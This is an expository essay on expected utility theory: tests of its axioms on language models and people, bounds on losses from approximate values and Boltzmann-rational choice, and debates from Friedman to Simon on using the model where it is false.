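Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used this approach in 2025. According to Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, they found that larger models mostly satisfy the expected-utility axioms but sometimes have unappealing goals. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They asked about four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and adopting various policies. Each model's fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting, with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

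The fits are good, but they test only part of the theory. Most of the outcomes included a number of lives saved, and a simple preference for larger numbers would make many of the choices easy to predict. Accuracy was lowest, at 0.921, for policies, where no such numbers could help. The outcomes were also certain, so the fits are evidence of a consistent ranking but not of independence or continuity. The gap between two utilities here measures how reliably a model picks one outcome over the other, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern measured it by the odds an agent will accept.

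### Testing the axioms on language models

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in January 2026.

| Axiom | Test | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Ask the same question with the options in both orders | Refusing to compare them, or changing the answer |
| Transitivity | Ask about every pair among three options | A circle of preferences |
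| Continuity | Compare a certain $20 with a gamble on $30 or $10, raising the chance of $30 in steps of five points | Switching more than once |
| Independence | Add the same third prize to both options | Reversing the preference |

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering followed the axioms more often than models that didn't. But in the continuity and independence tests, the model's instructions were to maximise its money. In one independence test question, the model chose between a 67 per cent chance of $30 and a 67 per cent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. To pass, a model has to follow an instruction and compare two numbers, whereas Allais's subjects had to decide for themselves how much a guaranteed million mattered to them.

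It also isn't always clear whose preferences a language model's answers reflect. Asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, one model reasoned that it should answer "indifferent" because an AI can't receive money, but then chose the $30. When Tak and colleagues told models to imagine mild fear, the models never gambled. Fear may also change a person's attitude to risk, but a single sentence rarely changes it so completely.

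In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to pick an investment, without specifying a goal. The models were given each investment's expected return and how much that return varied. They had to answer with a single *token*, the unit of text they produce at each step, so they had no room to reason. Their choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. They did much worse when irrelevant features of the menu changed. How strongly a model favoured an investment could change when that investment moved to another place on the list, or when a third, clearly worse investment was added.

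All twelve models were averse to risk when choosing investments, to different degrees. But in Tak and colleagues' experiments, reasoning models given no goal mostly chose the gamble with the highest expected payoff. Both findings can hold because the tasks differ. Someone with time to think can work out the expected payoff of an 80 per cent chance of $100 by multiplying the two numbers. The investments came with their expected returns already stated, so the model had to decide straight away how much extra variation was worth accepting.

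Andrews cites less favourable results. Chadwick and colleagues (2025) found that language models had circular preferences, which a trader could use as money pumps. Wen (2025) gave models a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, and found that their spending choices became much less consistent with any utility function. Andrews suggests fixing one role for each test, since there is no obvious reason for a model to have the same preferences in every role.

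### Putting prices on someone else's preferences

Some programs use a language model to turn a person's description of her preferences into numbers, then use those numbers to choose for her. In August 2026, Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested whether such numbers are consistent with one another in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*.

Suppose a language model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $400 for flight X, which costs $350, and up to $300 for flight Y, which costs $280. She would then gain $50 from X and $20 from Y, so Y would have to be $30 cheaper to be as good as X. If we ask the model directly how much Y's price would have to change to make the flights equally good, and its answer is that Y could cost $10 more, no pair of dollar values for the flights fits all its answers. A program would book X if it used the separate estimates and Y if it used the direct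 comparison.

Ford and colleagues put 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels to six language models, and asked each question 15 times to separate lasting disagreements from random variation. They allowed any value for each item and assumed only that the benefit of an offer is its value minus its price. They divided the questions into nine groups for each model. Five models were inconsistent in all nine, and the sixth in four.

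| | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| Average error of the best-fitting values, flights and apartments | 1.6% to 6.1% of the listed price |
| Average error of the best-fitting values, hotels | 18.9% to 44.9% of the listed price |
| Comparisons where the two kinds of question clearly disagree | 41.7% to 87.5% |
| Comparisons where they clearly favour different offers | 2.1% to 12.5% |

The disagreement was therefore common, but it changed which offer came out better in only a small share of cases. The study doesn't establish that models are worse at this than people, whose stated prices also depend on how a researcher asks. It also doesn't establish which kind of question is a better guide to what the person wants.

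### From preferences to effort

Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it had ranked highly. They set writing tasks as contests and promised that a sponsor would bring about some outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Other language models then judged which of the two entries was better, without seeing the promised outcome.

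| Comparison | How often the first entry won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best against not urging it | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try harder produced better entries, so the result can't be explained by their already doing their best. The result for harmful outcomes also shows that a promised outcome can affect the writing. Larger gaps in utility made no difference, and even a promise to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than no promise.

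A language model may not have believed in the sponsor or connected better writing with a better chance of winning. In either case, an expected-utility maximiser would have little reason to try harder. Zhou and Ackerman tested only writing tasks and left out the most capable models because of the cost. Still, their result is strong evidence against assuming that a utility function fitted to a model's stated choices will predict what it does elsewhere.

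### How all the results can be true

A single system could produce all of these results. For example, it might always choose a flight over a train and a train over a bus, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 would predict its choices perfectly. It might answer that a traveller would pay $200 for the flight and $150 for the train, which implies that the train would have to be $50 cheaper to be equally attractive, but answer $20 when asked for that difference directly. When told to maximise money, it might multiply probabilities by prizes correctly and pass a test of the independence axiom. Yet it might write the same essay whether the promised reward for a good one was a flight or a bus ticket.

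The system's ranking never changes, because a ranking needs only the order of its utilities. The prices also need the gaps to agree from one question to the next. In the independence test, the instructions supply the goal, so passing it reveals little about what the system would want without them. The essay requires the ranking to influence a different activity, which nothing in the axioms guarantees. (The prices are also the system's judgements about a traveller, who may not share its ranking.)

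People show a similar gap when they agree that one option is better but choose another. For language models, the gap may be narrower for some kinds of behaviour than for others. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' donation advice and refusals of requests followed their measured preferences, but the effects of those preferences on task performance were mixed or absent.

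## If the assumptions hold only roughly, is the model roughly right?

Neither people nor language models fit the model exactly, so its users have to hope that small departures do little harm. Whether they do depends on the kind of departure. The machine owner's preferences might only nearly satisfy the axioms. Or her preferences might be perfectly consistent, but her estimates of what a good and a worn machine are worth slightly wrong. Or she might know both values and still sometimes choose the worse action.

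### Preferences that nearly satisfy the axioms

Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, consider agents whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous but violate independence slightly. As in the proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, they find the gamble between the best and worst prizes that the agent considers exactly as good as a given lottery. The lottery's score is that gamble's chance of the best prize. For an expected-utility maximiser, the score of a mixture is the weighted average of the scores of its parts. Under their relaxed axiom, *ε-reduction*, the score must differ from that average by less than ε.

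Suppose the raffle player scores the dinner at 1, the cinema ticket at 0.7, the coffee at 0.3 and nothing at 0, and ε is 0.02. Consider a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of the ticket, a 30 per cent chance of the coffee and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. Its expected utility is 0.35 + 0.09 = 0.44. We can build this lottery by taking a 60 per cent chance of the coffee and mixing it half and half with the ticket. The 60 per cent chance of the coffee has an expected utility of 0.18, so she scores it between 0.16 and 0.20. Averaging that score with the ticket's 0.7 gives between 0.43 and 0.45, and a second error of up to 0.02 puts her final score between 0.41 and 0.47.

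A lottery with n possible outcomes takes n − 1 such steps, so its score is within (n − 1)ε of its expected utility. For three outcomes this bound is 0.04, a little looser than our 0.03 because the theorem doesn't account for later mixing shrinking earlier errors. The player must therefore prefer one three-outcome lottery to another if its expected utility is more than 0.08 higher. If a friend chose between such lotteries for her by expected utility, she would lose at most the equivalent of an 8 per cent chance of the dinner.

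The guarantee is weaker if we relax independence itself. Under *ε-independence*, if L ~ M, then for any N and p there is some p′ within ε of p such that

pL + (1 − p)N ~ p′M + (1 − p′)N.

With n prizes, some expected-utility function is then within n²ε of the agent's scores. For ten prizes and ε = 0.01, the permitted gap is 1, which is the whole scale, so the bound is uninformative. Under ε-reduction, the gap would be at most 0.09.

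Chambers and Echenique gauge how large ε is for real people using Kahneman and Tversky's two choices between a chance of winning 3,000 and a chance of winning 4,000. They model the usual answers with a version of prospect theory that other researchers had fitted to data. In this model, raising the 25 per cent chance of 3,000 to 27 per cent is enough to remove the conflict with independence.

The violation is larger than that suggests, because that concerns only four lotteries and ε has to cover every lottery. By the same formula, $1,100 for certain is as good as a 54 per cent chance of $4,000. Under expected utility, a 50 per cent chance of $1,100 would then be as good as a 27 per cent chance of $4,000, but for this person it is only as good as an 18 per cent chance. So ε must be at least 0.09. An expected-utility model of this person would still be right about choices where one option is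 much better, but it could easily be wrong about close ones.

### Violations that grow

When probabilities are not given, the size of the stakes matters too. A *maxmin* agent considers a range of probabilities and values each option at its lowest expected payment across that range. Suppose she thinks the chance of rain is between 40 and 60 per cent. A bet that pays £100 if it rains is worth £40 to her, and so is a bet that pays £100 if it stays dry. But a mixture of half of each bet pays £50 whatever the weather, so she values it at £50, which is £10 more than the average value of the two bets.

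If we multiply every payment by a hundred, the difference becomes £1,000. Chambers and Echenique show that if the violation never exceeds ε pounds, whatever the stakes, some expected-utility function is always within 2ε pounds of the agent's valuations. No such limit exists for the maxmin agent. An expected-utility model that gives rain a 50 per cent probability overvalues each bet by £10 at the smaller stakes and by £1,000 at the larger. But the error is always a tenth of the payment, so the model may be good enough for someone who knows the stakes will stay small.

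Much the same happens with discounting. The hyperbolic discounter who divides a reward by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives would need 3,100 in 30 days to match 100 today, but only about 197 in 60 days to match 100 in 30 days. With a constant discount factor the two amounts would be equal, but her first is about 16 times her second. This ratio grows without limit as the delays lengthen, so no constant discount factor stays close to her preferences at every date.

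Another person discounts at a constant rate but takes an extra 10 per cent off anything that isn't immediate. Her answers to such questions never differ by a factor of more than 1.11. Chambers and Echenique prove that if the factor is always below 1 + ε, some constant-rate discount curve is within a factor of e^ε of the agent's own at every date. So although she favours the present, some constant-rate model matches the weight she gives to every date to within about 12 per cent.

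### Values that nearly satisfy the Bellman equation

Suppose an MDP describes the agent's goal exactly, but she has only an estimate V̂ of the optimal values V*. She can test the estimate with one round of value iteration. If no state's value changes by more than δ, its *Bellman error* is at most δ.

Let e be the largest gap between V̂ and V* in any state. A round of updating leaves V* where it is and shrinks the gap to at most γe. It also moves V̂ by at most δ. The original gap can't exceed the sum of these, so e ≤ δ + γe, and hence

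e ≤ δ/(1 − γ).

*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) credits this bound to Evan Porteus. The bound is useful because calculating δ does not require knowing V*.

They then ask how much an agent loses by acting on values that are wrong by at most ε. The agent is *greedy*, meaning that it picks whichever action looks best according to V̂. Consider the state where it loses the most, and call that loss L. At worst, V̂ underrates what follows the best action by ε and overrates what follows the chosen one by ε. Both errors lie one step ahead, so the chosen action can be worse by at most 2γε, provided that the agent acts optimally afterwards. It doesn't, because it goes on acting on V̂, but from the next state on it can't lose more than L. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, which gives

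L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

| Largest possible error or loss | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in values, if the Bellman error is 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Loss from acting on values that are wrong by 1 | 2 | 18 | 198 |
| Loss from acting on values with a Bellman error of 1 | 4 | 180 | 19,800 |

The last row combines the two bounds, as the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* do. Singh and Yee show that the loss may rise by a further 2α/(1 − γ) if each reward in the model is also wrong by up to α.

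Rawat calls the bound on greedy choice "pessimistic but finite". At high discount factors it can be too pessimistic to be useful. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, so the bound of 198 on the agent's loss at ε = 1 adds no information. The bound is informative here only when ε is below about 0.5.

### Why these are worst cases

The machine owner's problem has cases at both extremes. With γ = 0.9, replacing a worn machine costs her 9 now, so she should replace it if a good machine is worth over 10 more than a worn one. The true values are 53.45 and 43.10, a difference of 10.34.

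After four rounds of value iteration, her estimated values are 24.22 and 13.76. Both are about 29 too low, so the bound on her loss is 528. But she loses nothing, because the difference between the estimates, 10.46, still leads her to replace worn machines. Most of her error is the same for both values, and adding the same amount to every value never changes a choice.

Suppose instead that she undervalues a good machine by 0.173 and overvalues a worn one by 0.173. The difference in value now appears to be just under 10, so she never replaces a worn machine. If she starts with a worn machine, she gets 40 instead of 43.10. Her loss of 3.10 is almost as large as the bound allows, which is 18 × 0.173, or 3.11.

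The loss is this large only if her errors point in opposite directions in just the wrong states and her mistake keeps returning her to the state where she makes it. She loses only 0.31 by running a worn machine for one period too long. She loses ten times as much here because the machine stays worn and she makes the same choice forever. If it broke down at the end of the period and she had to replace it, she would make the mistake far less often.

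*Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2026) uses this idea to get more realistic bounds. It weights the loss from the mistake in each state by how often the agent's actual policy visits that state, so a bad estimate for a state the agent rarely reaches adds very little to the bound.

However, the worst case can occur. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2012) constructs an MDP in which an agent using value iteration, with a fresh error in every round, loses exactly as much as the corresponding bound allows. It also shows that a policy built from the last m rounds has a smaller bound on its loss than the last policy alone. With γ = 0.9 and m = 10, the bound is about 85 per cent smaller.

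A small loss may not mean success, either. Singh and Yee warn that if the agent's only task is to reach a goal, heavy discounting can make the loss small even when the agent fails completely. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and is 50 steps away. With γ = 0.9, reaching it is worth about 0.005 at the start, so an agent that never gets there loses only about 0.005.

### Right about the best policy, wrong about the rest

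These bounds assume that the MDP gets the agent's preferences right. The cliff walker's model didn't, because it had the right optimal policy but ranked other policies wrongly.

Pitis shows how to build such a model for any agent that satisfies his seven axioms and has an optimal policy. Let U*(s) be the true value of acting optimally from s, and let U*(s, a) be the true value of taking action a first. Choose any fixed γ below 1 and define the reward as

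R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ E[U*(s′)].

If the agent takes a and then acts optimally, adding back the discounted value of the next state gives U*(s, a). So the model correctly scores any one-time departure from the optimal policy. Pitis calls this model the *optimizing MDP* and proves that it is unique for each γ. But we choose the discount factor γ, and that choice affects the scores when the agent departs from the optimal policy more than once.

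Suppose a woman ought to buy a house. Buying it now would be worth 100 to her. Until she buys it, she rents either a comfortable flat or a cheap, damp room. Each month in the flat gives a reward of 45 and multiplies the value of what follows by 0.5. Each month in the room gives no reward and multiplies the value of what follows by 0.96. The table compares her real values with those of the optimizing MDP for γ = 0.9.

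| Plan | Flat, real value | Flat, in the model | Room, real value | Room, in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wait one month, then buy | 95 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| Wait two months, then buy | 92.5 | 90.5 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| Never buy | 90 | 50 | 0 | 60 |

If she will buy within a month, the model's recommendation is optimal. But if she always puts off buying, the model recommends the room even though the flat is much better for her.

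Pitis derives an exact relation between a policy's shortfall in the model and its real shortfall. When the agent stays in one state for ever and the true multiplier there is Γ, the relation is simple:

real loss = (1 − γ)/(1 − Γ) × loss in the model.

In the flat, a loss of 50 in the model becomes a real loss of 50 × 0.1/0.5 = 10. In the room, a loss of 40 in the model becomes a real loss of 40 × 0.1/0.04 = 100. Reducing the model's loss to zero therefore reduces the real loss to zero, but until then, a change of policy that lowers the loss in the model can raise the real loss.

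This matters because agents with limited time, memory or information may never find the optimal policy. Pitis suggests that preferences over everything an agent might do could be so complex that no agent, human or artificial, will ever act on them optimally. A guarantee about the optimal policy would then describe a policy that no agent follows. As remedies, he proposes that the designer either specify the varying multipliers as well as the rewards, or have the agent first choose among broad goals and then use a separate MDP to pursue each one. The second remedy helps if people can rank goals more reliably than detailed plans.

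### Choices that nearly maximise

An agent may also have correct values and still not always choose the best action. In the usual model of this, *Boltzmann rationality*, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. With two actions, the chance of choosing the better one is

1/(1 + exp(−β × the difference in value)).

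Suppose the two actions always differ in value by 1.

| β | Chance of choosing the better action | Average loss per choice | Total loss if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The total discounted loss is the loss per choice divided by 1 − γ. Agents make large mistakes less often than small ones. At β = 1, an agent chooses the better of two actions 95 per cent of the time if their values differ by 3. Only the product of β and this difference matters, so measuring rewards in pence instead of pounds divides β by 100. We therefore can't interpret a β of 3 without knowing the units of reward.

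Designers use this model to work out a reward function from people's choices. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, for example, people compare pairs of outputs from a language model, and a program searches for rewards that would make their answers likely. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that designers usually give β a single fixed value to represent how noisy the answers are overall. This works well if people's mistakes resemble random noise, but not if they make the same mistake most of the time, as the driver does.

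The model doesn't describe someone who is still learning, either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes that the learner's choices are Boltzmann-rational given her current estimates, and separately that those estimates approach the truth. A model that assumed only Boltzmann rationality would represent her early mistakes as a permanent inability to choose well.

The model also excludes little behaviour if we may choose the rewards freely. Stahl starts with any rule that gives each action a probability in each state and sets the value of an action to the logarithm of its probability. If someone orders tea 73 per cent of the time and coffee otherwise, tea's value is about 1 higher than coffee's, and with β = 1 the model reproduces her choices exactly. Subtracting the discounted value of what follows an action from the action's value then gives its reward. This method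 fails only when someone's choice probabilities in the same state change over time, and adding the date to the state fixes that. Stahl concludes that economists should stop describing behaviour as optimisation and look for rules that predict it.

### The soft Bellman equation

For agents that choose at random in this way, researchers often replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smoother function:

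V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)].

This is the *soft Bellman equation*, where the sum runs over the available actions. Suppose β = 1 and two actions are worth 1 and 0. The agent gets 0.73 on average, but the equation gives the state a value of log(e + 1) = 1.31. The extra 0.58 is a bonus equal to 1/β times the *entropy* of the choice, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread across the actions.

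The bonus conflicts with the independence axiom, which requires a lottery to be worth the average of its parts. It even makes the state worth more than its best action. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (July 2026), Pitis proposes avoiding this conflict by separating *chance*, which the world imposes on the agent, from *choice*, which the agent makes, and applying independence only to chance. An agent that makes its own choice could have chosen differently, so the choice may be worth more to it than a lottery with the same odds.

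He keeps the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency for plans that involve no random choices, and assumes that the agent averages over chance events in the usual way. For choices, he adds *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), which has two parts. Under *policy IIA*, the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values, whatever other actions are available. Under *value IIA*, an action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed. He also assumes that better actions are more likely and that improving an action never makes the agent worse off.

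Policy IIA determines how the probabilities depend on the actions' values. Suppose the agent is k times as likely to choose one action as another that is worth 1 less. If three actions are worth 2, 1 and 0, it is k times as likely to choose the best as the middle one, and k times as likely to choose the middle one as the worst. It is therefore k² times as likely to choose the best as the worst. Extending this to differences of every size shows that the ratio of two actions' probabilities must be an exponential function of their difference in value, which is the Boltzmann rule.

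Value IIA then fixes the bonus. We can build a menu by adding one action at a time, and its final value can't depend on the order. Pitis proves that adding an action must therefore raise the menu's value by −(1/β) log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent then chooses the new action. In our example, starting with the action worth 1 and adding the other, which has a 27 per cent chance of being chosen, gives 1 + 0.31 = 1.31. Starting with the action worth 0 and adding the better one, which has a 73 per cent chance, gives 0 + 1.31 = 1.31. Substituting the menu's value into the ordinary Bellman relation gives the soft equation.

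An agent that follows it with a fixed γ and n actions per state loses at most log(n)/(β(1 − γ)) of actual expected reward. For two actions and γ = 0.9, this bound is 6.9 at β = 1 and 2.3 at β = 3. Raising β never lowers the actual expected reward.

If discount factors can exceed 1, the soft equation may have no finite solution. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 and halves the value of what follows, while another gives a reward of −25 and doubles it. The best policy is to always take the first action, which has a value of 20. But the soft equation has no finite solution for β below about 0.38. The bonus raises the value of the future, which makes doubling it more attractive, which raises its value again. Pitis's axiom of horizon continuity rules out such cases by requiring the distant future to stop mattering under every policy.

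### Near-duplicate actions

The doubtful premise is IIA. Suppose a language model is choosing among 11 equally valuable answers, ten of which paraphrase one another while the other makes a different point. Policy IIA implies that every answer is equally likely, so the language model gives one of the paraphrases 91 per cent of the time. Someone who saw this as a choice between two points would expect each half the time. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, because painting half the buses a new colour shouldn't make more commuters take the bus instead of driving.

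The duplicates distort values as well as probabilities. With β = 1, the soft Bellman equation adds log 11 = 2.40 to the value of the state with 11 answers, but would add only log 2 = 0.69 if each point had one wording. The difference is hard to see as the value of being able to choose, since an agent that followed the equation would give up to 1.7 in reward to reach a state with nine more ways of saying the same thing.

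Not every sensible random rule satisfies IIA, either. Suppose an agent is unsure what its actions are worth, so it draws a guess for each from its beliefs and takes the action with the highest guess. It believes action a is equally likely to be worth 2 or 5, and action b is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. When these are the only options, the agent picks a three times as often as b. If we add a third action that is certainly worth 3, it picks a only twice as often.

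Pitis acknowledges these limits in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. He recommends IIA only where the actions are genuinely distinct, and describes Value IIA as a strong assumption on which much of the result depends. He also concedes that the theorem assumes that choosing has value without explaining why. His reason for the premise is that an agent can adapt its choice to what it has learned. That is a good reason for an agent that may still learn something, but an agent that already knows the value of every action gets the same bonus. A designer who doesn't want the agent to value choice for its own sake can keep the ordinary Bellman equation.

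The theorem also requires at least three actions. With only two, any rule that favours the better action more strongly as the difference grows satisfies Policy IIA. The theorem therefore gives no special support to the Boltzmann rule in the paired comparisons used to train language models.

Economists deal with duplicates by grouping similar actions, so that the agent chooses a group and then an action within it. A second parameter controls how much a group's size matters. At one value the ten paraphrases keep their 91 per cent share, at half that value they get 76 per cent, and as the parameter approaches zero their share approaches 50 per cent. But the designer must first decide which answers make the same point.

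## Why use the model where it is known to be false?

A traffic planner can forecast well with a model that is wrong about many individual drivers, as long as their mistakes cancel out. Economists have long defended expected utility theory in a similar way. In 1948, Friedman and Savage considered the objection that nobody consults a "wiggly utility curve" before buying insurance. In a reply that Starmer (2004) quotes in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, they claimed only that people making certain kinds of decision behave as if they knew the odds and calculated expected utilities, so the only test of the theory is whether it predicts those decisions well enough.

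### The billiard player

Friedman developed the argument in a 1953 essay, using the example of an expert billiard player. We could predict his shots very well by supposing that he judges every angle exactly, knows the formulas for the paths of the balls and solves them in an instant. He does none of this, and if asked how he picks a shot, he may say that he just figures it out. We trust the prediction because he must make close to the best shots to be an expert. Friedman thought that, similarly, a firm probably won't last long unless its prices come close to maximising its returns, however it sets them.

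The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics* explains that Friedman judged an economic theory only by its predictions about what economists want it to explain, such as prices and quantities sold. A survey in which managers deny maximising profits would therefore not count against a theory that assumes they do. But he accepted that a formula works only in some cases, and he regarded a statement of those cases as part of the hypothesis. The formula for falling in a vacuum, for example, works for a metal ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather.

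The billiard argument is strongest where people get a lot of practice and those who do badly drop out. It gives little reason to expect good choices from someone picking a pension for the first time. Another difficulty, raised by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon in 1962, is that nobody has observed that firms are at their most profitable positions. An observer would have to work out those positions, and is no better placed to do so than the firms are.

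Friedman and Savage also argued in 1952 that the axioms' appeal is indirect evidence for the theory, since people probably don't often break principles they accept. Starmer objects that accepting a principle is different from following it. To connect the two, we would need evidence about how people make choices, which the "as if" argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

### When conditions change

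The philosopher Daniel Hausman compares Friedman's rule to judging a used car by a test drive and refusing to look under the bonnet. Looking would be pointless if a test drive could cover everything the car will ever do, but it covers only a small sample. The state of the engine therefore matters, especially to someone who plans to use the car in new conditions.

In economics, the new conditions are often a new policy. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a model's success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can predict the effects of a policy. Suppose households spend 90p of each extra pound when they expect a rise in income to last, and 10p when they expect it to be a one-off. If seven-eighths of past increases were lasting, a forecaster will find that households spend 80p of each extra pound on average. If the government then sends each household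 a single payment of £1,000, the forecaster will predict that each spends £800, but each will spend £100. The households' goals have not changed. The forecaster's rule failed because it only summarised how they pursued those goals when most increases lasted.

Lucas wanted economists to work out how people's best decisions would change under a new policy, so his argument favours optimising models over fixed rules only if people do adjust this way. Suppose an observer fits a utility function to a driver who takes the motorway out of habit. He will conclude that she doesn't much mind delays and predict that she will switch once the back road is quick enough. If she keeps to her habit, his utility function fails for the same reason as the forecaster's rule.

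### Few numbers, definite predictions

A false model may still be worth using because it is simple. Simon pointed out that once we know an agent's goals, the rational action depends only on the agent's situation. We can then make a prediction without studying the agent's psychology.

In Bernoulli's example of a merchant insuring his cargo, a single number is enough to predict what the merchant will pay on another route. If Bernoulli's formula fits him, and he would pay at most 800 rubles to insure his 10,000-ruble cargo when five ships in a hundred sink, the rest of his fortune must be about 5,043 rubles. The formula then predicts that he will pay up to about 1,557 rubles on a route where ten ships in a hundred sink. If he refuses to pay more than 1,200, the model is wrong. A model that weighted each probability separately could not predict what he would pay on the second route until someone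 had seen how he treated a 10 per cent risk.

Definite predictions can still be bad, but a simpler model sometimes predicts almost as well as a more complex one. In the large online study of gambles, prospect theory was only slightly better than expected utility at predicting which gamble most people would choose.

The model is also less simple in complicated settings. In *The Cost of Rational Agency*, Moss examines an IBM team's model of a market where programs buy and sell news articles. The team assumed that each article belongs to one category, that no two articles repeat the same information and that consumers don't differ. Moss suspects the team made these assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable.

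His own model assumes only that traders must cover their costs and want to stay in business. A broker can therefore survive only if the gap between its buying and selling prices is smaller than the costs it saves the other traders. For example, suppose trading directly costs a buyer £3 in time and a seller £2, while using a broker costs them £1 and 50p. The broker saves them £3.50 in total, so its price gap must be below £3.50. This result helps to decide whether a market needs brokers, but it doesn't predict what price a broker will charge.

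### Separating beliefs from goals

The driver's utilities are 10, 9 and 0 for trips of 20, 30 and 60 minutes. With a 20 per cent chance of a queue, the motorway is worth 8 to her and the back road 9, so she should take the back road. If the radio reports that the chance has fallen to 5 per cent, the motorway is worth 9.5 and she should switch. She should also switch if the chance stays at 20 per cent but her boss cancels the meeting, raising the utility of a 60-minute trip to, say, 7, because the motorway is then worth 9.4. The modeller works out each new choice by changing one number and keeping the rest, which isn't possible with only a record of the roads she took on past mornings.

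The method works only if the modeller can tell which number has changed. Suppose someone acts as though a 1 per cent chance were a 5 per cent chance. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that if we measure beliefs by choices, 5 per cent is her degree of belief. But she might know the odds and enjoy long shots. Better information would change her behaviour only if she has misjudged the chance. People's weights tend to be closer to the real probabilities when they have seen how often each result occurs.

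### Setting a target and measuring mistakes

A designer can use the model without believing it describes anyone, because she is deciding what a system should do. If she programs a satnav to minimise expected journey time, it can compare roads she never considered. The satnav usually has to approximate, for instance by looking only a few steps ahead, but she can compare two approximations by how many minutes each one adds to the expected journey time.

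However, the target may be wrong. This satnav would send the driver down the motorway because it is quicker on average, and she would sometimes miss her meeting.

We can also use the model to measure people's mistakes. By her own utilities, the driver loses 1 unit each morning she takes the motorway out of habit. But sometimes people cannot meet the model's standard. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes offering someone £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic the person already accepts, so an ideal agent would collect the money. It would be strange to say that everyone who failed to answer in time had made a £100 mistake.

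### Bounded rationality

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953) proposes treating limits on calculation as constraints on an agent, like an animal's top speed. In one example, a man selling his house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and he takes the first that is high enough. He raises his standard if good offers are easy to find and lowers it if they are hard to find. Someone choosing a job can likewise set separate standards for salary, climate and pleasant work, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

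This is called *satisficing*. Simon published a polished version of the paper in 1955 and first used the term "bounded rationality" in 1957, according to Competition Policy International, which reprinted the paper.

Satisficing can coincide with optimising. Suppose a seller receives one offer a week, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. If each week of waiting costs him $1,500, waiting is worth $14,250 according to the Bellman equation, so he should accept $15,000. If each week costs only $500, waiting is worth $16,500, and he should hold out for $18,000. But he needs to know the odds to calculate this, whereas Simon's seller can adjust his standard as offers come in.

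### The cost of thinking

Researchers in artificial intelligence later proposed a standard that a limited agent can meet. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program the same machine could run would do better. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) apply this idea to people, modeling them as making the best use of limited time and computing power. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes the approach as including the cost of thinking in the utility function. It adds that some AI safety proposals have adopted this approach because AI systems may have to serve people with limited cognitive abilities and possibly irrational preferences.

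Suppose the radio has reported the traffic at every junction, and the driver could work out from these reports whether the motorway will be clear. If she did, she would take the motorway on clear days and the back road on the others, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8. Her rule of thumb, always taking the back road, is worth 9. Suppose also that thinking for less time would get her part of the way to the answer.

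| Minutes of thought | Value of the road she picks | After costs, at 0.15 a minute | After costs, at 0.60 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rule of thumb) | 9.0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.35 | 8.90 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 9.40 | 8.50 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 9.35 | 8.00 |

On a relaxed morning, when each minute of thinking subtracts 0.15 from her payoff, she should think for two minutes, but when she is in a hurry and each minute subtracts 0.60, she should use the rule of thumb. The standard model cannot represent this choice, because its agents already know everything that follows from their evidence.

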